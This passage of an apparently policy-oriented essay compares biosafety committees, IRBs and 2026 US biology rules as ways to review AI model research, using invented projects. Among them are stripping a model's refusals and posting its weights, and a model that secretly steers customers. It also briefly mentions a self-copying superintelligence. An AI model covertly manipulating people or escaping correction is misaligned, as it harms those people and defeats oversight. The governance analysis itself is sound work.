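Biosafety committees grew out of concern about what research might produce, rather than about research subjects. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that an altered microbe could escape and spread. They called for a voluntary pause in 1974. NIH then issued guidelines requiring a local committee to assess such work, as Jordan recounts. By September 2019, 1,362 of these committees were registered with NIH.

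Their authority comes from NIH funding. Institutions that do this kind of research must follow the guidelines as a condition of an NIH award, and the condition applies beyond the funded project. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement policy in August 2026. It would require a university that receives any NIH funding to apply the rules to all its covered biomedical research, whoever paid for it. If a university did not comply, NIH could add conditions to its awards or end them. By contrast, the federal government can no longer use a university's Common Rule assurance to oversee its privately funded studies.

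NIH also requires each biosafety committee to have at least five members who together have the expertise to assess the work. At least two of them must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. High-containment laboratories also need a biosafety officer on the committee. An IRB, by contrast, can lack a machine learning expert without breaking its rules.

Committees start from four risk groups, which rank organisms by their danger to people, based on how severe the disease is, how easily it spreads and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. Four biosafety levels describe laboratory precautions, from ordinary good practice to sealed facilities. A committee decides which level an experiment needs by looking at the organism, what the researchers plan to do with it, and their training and equipment. Under the draft policy, some cases would also go to NIH, such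 as a request to handle one of the most dangerous organisms with fewer precautions than usual.

Much of this work is mundane. Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2026) records that in January 2026 the committee approved one laboratory's registration "with edits". The committee noted that everyone had finished their training and that the work was in the lowest risk group and at the lowest biosafety level. It then asked the researcher to add two viruses missing from the form and to say which generation of one of them the laboratory was using. An equivalent question for Project A would be which version of the base model the student had downloaded.

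Universities must publicly post such minutes for meetings held since June 1, 2025, after removing anything they are allowed to withhold, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). NIH also publishes the members' names.

### Could a biosafety committee take on a model?

The draft policy would extend the committees' work beyond recombinant and synthetic genetic material, which the present guidelines cover, to toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that can cause brain disease), and natural organisms that cause human disease. It would also let one committee member or a small group approve several kinds of low-risk work (NIH, 2026). NIH took comments until October 19, 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

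Everything on the new list is physical. AI appears in the definition of a "novel agent", where NIH gives the example of an organism made using synthetic biology together with AI. The organism would need review, but the model that helped design it would not. *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to NIH's policies, says the existing rules likewise apply to AI work only if it involves physical experiments that the rules cover.

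Still, the draft allows a university to give its committee duties that go beyond the policy. A university could therefore ask the committee to review model weights, as it could ask its IRB. The committee would bring useful experience in matching precautions to hazards, inspecting laboratories and investigating accidents. However, NIH would enforce only its own policy on biohazards, not the university's additions. The committee's virologists also might not know whether a jailbroken model was more dangerous than the ones already online.

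Biosafety committees may also lack time for this work. When NIH began its biosafety review, it called the committees the front line of oversight and invited university leaders to reassess whether the committees got as much support as the boards for human and animal research. A university that thinks its biosafety committee is understaffed should probably use the committee's methods to review models without giving the committee the extra work.

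### Jordan's committee for AI research

Jordan's 2019 proposal takes roughly this approach. Her Artificial Intelligence Review Committee would have at least seven members, with expertise in designing and programming AI, and at least one would come from outside the institution. The committee would decide what harm a particular project could do and how likely that harm was. It would not judge whether AI research is worthwhile in general or criticise a project's methods.

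She takes two things from IRBs, a short statement of principles like the Belmont Report and a formal assurance to the government. She takes from animal research committees the idea that specialists should have real power, as veterinarians do. Most of the structure comes from biosafety, including four risk groups for AI and a federal committee that would take the hardest cases. That committee would need authority from Congress.

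Jordan's risk groups are the least convincing part of her proposal. She ranks systems mainly by how far they could interfere with people's decisions, welfare and sense of self. Group 1 includes a program that adjusts a video game to its player, group 2 autocorrect that makes people worse at spelling, group 3 a machine that forms emotional bonds, and group 4 a superintelligence that copies itself beyond anyone's control. She was writing three years before ChatGPT, and a model that helps a stranger commit fraud has no obvious place on this scale.

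Project B fits better than Project A. A model that secretly steers customers interferes with their decisions to a limited extent, which suggests group 2, so the laboratory would need approval before starting. The student in Project A could argue for much lighter treatment. Jordan would exempt researchers who buy a commercial system to study its characteristics, and would ask only for notice from those who take an existing system apart in the laboratory. Removing a model's refusals to see how easily they come off is similar to both. Her committee might therefore examine Project B closely and let Project A proceed with little or no review.

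Posting Project A's weights could require more review than building the model. Jordan reserves the highest level of review, by both the local and the federal committee, for cases that include deploying a system without a reliable way to correct it or switch it off. Nobody can switch off a model once strangers have downloaded it. If releasing the weights counts as deployment, the student could build the model after giving notice but would need both committees' approval to publish it. That result is sensible, but it depends on a broad reading of a category that Jordan probably meant for robots and autonomous software.

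The form she suggests would be useful even without the risk groups. Researchers would describe the system they plan to produce, its network access and security, the expected risks and benefits, any ties to industry, how they will share the results, and whether the work could have military or other harmful uses. IRB offices have little reason to ask for most of this.

Copying the biosafety system would also copy its weaknesses. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, argue that NIH, the main funder of the research it regulates, has handed too much authority to committees inside the institutions that do the research. The committees' members may not be objective about the risks, and they have to apply vague standards. Rules tied to grants also don't apply to much private work. Jordan warned that powerful interests could capture the committees,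 but her local committees would still consist largely of the researchers' colleagues.

### The July 2026 policy on dangerous biology

Biology has a second set of rules, for research that could help somebody cause an epidemic or similar disaster. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026 and released on July 28, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven listed ways, such as making a virus spread more easily or resist a vaccine, and that could have serious consequences for society. Research that only might have such a result can get funding once a new federal review body has confirmed that it falls outside the ban.

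The policy requires researchers and reviewers to weigh possible harm to public health, farming, the economy and national security, whether from information or from an escaped organism. The long-range effects clause bars IRBs from considering such harm. The government is evidently willing to have a university committee consider dangers to the whole population if they are biological.

A university that wants federal money for research with gain-of-function potential must set up a review entity of at least five people who know enough about the life sciences to judge the research. Members can't review work in which they have a conflict of interest. The entity analyses the risks and benefits with the researcher before the proposal goes in, and later checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the agreed plan. If the work unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the researcher must stop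 at once and tell the university and the funder within 24 hours. Breaking the rules can lead to the loss of eligibility for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The policy mentions models in a short passage on "in silico" research, which means research done on a computer. The policy applies if a proposal includes making or modifying a dangerous biological agent that resulted from computer work. It does not prohibit "purely computational" research, even when the purpose is to develop models or design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern". That exception covers research in a country the government has listed, or research outside the United States by a listed institution or person.

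So the policy treats the same model differently depending on where the work happens and who does it. Under the policy, a laboratory in Ohio could use a federal grant to build a model that designs viruses, but even a grant for a much weaker model would be unlawful if a listed institution abroad did the computing.

Research that the policy doesn't prohibit can still fall within it. A university that receives federal life sciences money must evaluate all its life sciences research, including bioinformatics (the use of computers to study biological data), against the policy's definitions. A model of viral genes would therefore seem to need an evaluation. But dangerous gain-of-function research has to be research "with a biological agent", which means an organism, an infectious material, a toxin or a component of one, and a file of weights is none of these. The researcher can evaluate the model,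 correctly conclude that the definition does not apply, and continue the work.

When applying for federal money, the researcher must put that conclusion in writing. The federal review body may audit up to a quarter of these statements each year, and a deliberately false one can lead to the same penalties as other violations. This gives researchers a reason to be honest about whether they will make an organism, but not to test what the model can do or secure the weights, because the policy requires neither.

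Instead, the White House science office will bring agencies together to monitor the overlap between biology and AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* pointed out that the administration had warned in 2025 that AI could help people make harmful pathogens. The 2024 federal policy encouraged universities to oversee computer research that could produce models directly enabling the design of an especially dangerous pathogen, whoever funded the work. The 2026 policy replaced it and does not include this recommendation, so a university that still reviews these models does so on its own initiative.

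SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some scientists who favour tighter rules worry the new policy's vague wording could make it harder to tell what the government will fund. Agencies were to set up the federal review body by October 18, 2026, and publish guidance by November 17. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that research the agency had already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay on hold until NIH's own requirements were ready. Universities have until January 16, 2027 to set up their review entities. A university choosing members anyway could add a machine learning specialist and a security officer, and have the same group review hazardous models.

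### Following three projects through the system

A biological model makes the gaps easier to see. In another invented example, Project C, a laboratory fine-tunes an open model of genetic sequences on viruses that infect people, to predict which mutations would help a virus evade immunity. The laboratory doesn't grow viruses or study patients. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors did something similar with Evo 2, a model whose developers had left such viruses out of its training data. Fine-tuning made it better at predicting the sequences of human viruses and the variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. The work could help vaccine designers, and perhaps also someone who wanted to make a virus more harmful.

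All three laboratories are at a US university with federal funding, and nobody outside the teams takes part in the research.

| Reviewer | Projects A and B | Project C on a computer | Project C if the laboratory makes a predicted virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRB | No review | No review | No review |
| Panel like Stanford's | Only if the team wants money from a participating fund; can delay the grant or advise against it | Same as A and B | Same as A and B |
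| Biosafety committee | No review | No review | Reviews the work before it starts; can refuse it or set precautions |
| July 2026 policy | Does not apply | Researcher and university evaluate it; no ban unless an entity of concern is involved | University and federal reviewers assess potential danger; no federal funding if it meets the definition |

Project C shows that the biological rules apply only once laboratory work is planned. If the team asks the model for a more evasive virus and wants to make it, several people have to agree first. None of them has a say if the team posts the weights and a stranger makes the virus in another country. They also have no say over a jailbroken chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen. Biosafety committees can become involved in tests of such chatbots, as one did in the Cambridge trial of novices, but only to review the laboratory work.

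Bloomfield and colleagues would deal with Project C through its training data. They sort data about viruses into five levels by how much it could help a model do something dangerous, and leave most biological data unrestricted. Researchers would use the most sensitive data inside secure computing systems and could not take out the raw weights of a model trained on it. An independent national board would write the rules. Local or regional committees would check researchers' classifications by a fixed deadline, with a right of appeal.

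This is more precise than asking a committee whether a model seems dangerous. It has limits even for biology, since the proposal covers only newly created data and much of what Project C needs may already be public. It would not cover Projects A and B, whose training data is ordinary text that another model wrote.

Projects A and B therefore get no compulsory review from any of these bodies. If the university wants a compulsory review, it will have to create one under its own policy and decide whether the reviewers can stop a project or only advise. The Stanford process suggests that researchers will tolerate a short statement and a conversation. For the few models that could do serious harm, the reviewers should also be able to deny the project access to the university's servers until the laboratory agrees to store the weights safely.

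### What a voluntary review should record

A university that reviews a model without a legal duty to do so still needs a written record, because students graduate and the weights may outlast everyone who remembers what they are for. The biological rules offer a reasonable pattern. NIH (2026) has drafted a standard form for biosafety minutes, and the July policy lists safeguards that a risk plan can include, such as strong cybersecurity, limits on access and a warning to the publisher before a paper goes in. For Project A, the file should cover at least these points:

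- The exact base model, the method of altering it, the source of the training data, and the IRB office's determination that there are no human subjects.
- What the altered model can do in tests, compared with the original and with jailbroken models that anyone can already download.
- Where each copy of the weights is, who can open it, and when the laboratory will delete it.
- What the student will publish. The paper, the code, the training data and the weights need separate decisions.
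- Who reviewed the project, what they know about such models, any conflicts of interest, what they decided and why.
- Which changes need a new review, such as a stronger base model, a new partner or a surprising test result.

The reviewers should also set an expiry date for their approval. NIH's draft lets a biosafety approval last up to three years, which is too long for a model. A jailbroken copy that looks hazardous this year may be weaker than free alternatives by next year, so the laboratory could then drop some precautions. The danger can also grow if someone finds a better way to use the same weights.

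Accidents need their own procedure. The draft policy in NIH (2026) would require reports of incidents such as exposures, equipment failures and loss of containment, with notice of the most serious within 24 hours. For a model, the equivalents would include a stolen laptop, a server left open to the internet or a copy that nobody can account for. The policy would also let universities report near misses in confidence to a separate national centre, and NIH would not use those reports to punish them unless someone had caught an infection or something had escaped. A student who finds model weights in a shared folder is more likely to report it under such a rule.

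Deciding how much to publish is harder. Biosafety committees post their minutes so that neighbours and other scientists can see what they approved, and a university reviewing models could do the same. But minutes that named the most capable jailbroken model on campus and the server it was on would help someone steal it. The university could publish the type of project, the decision and the reasons for it, and keep the storage details and sensitive test results in a restricted file.
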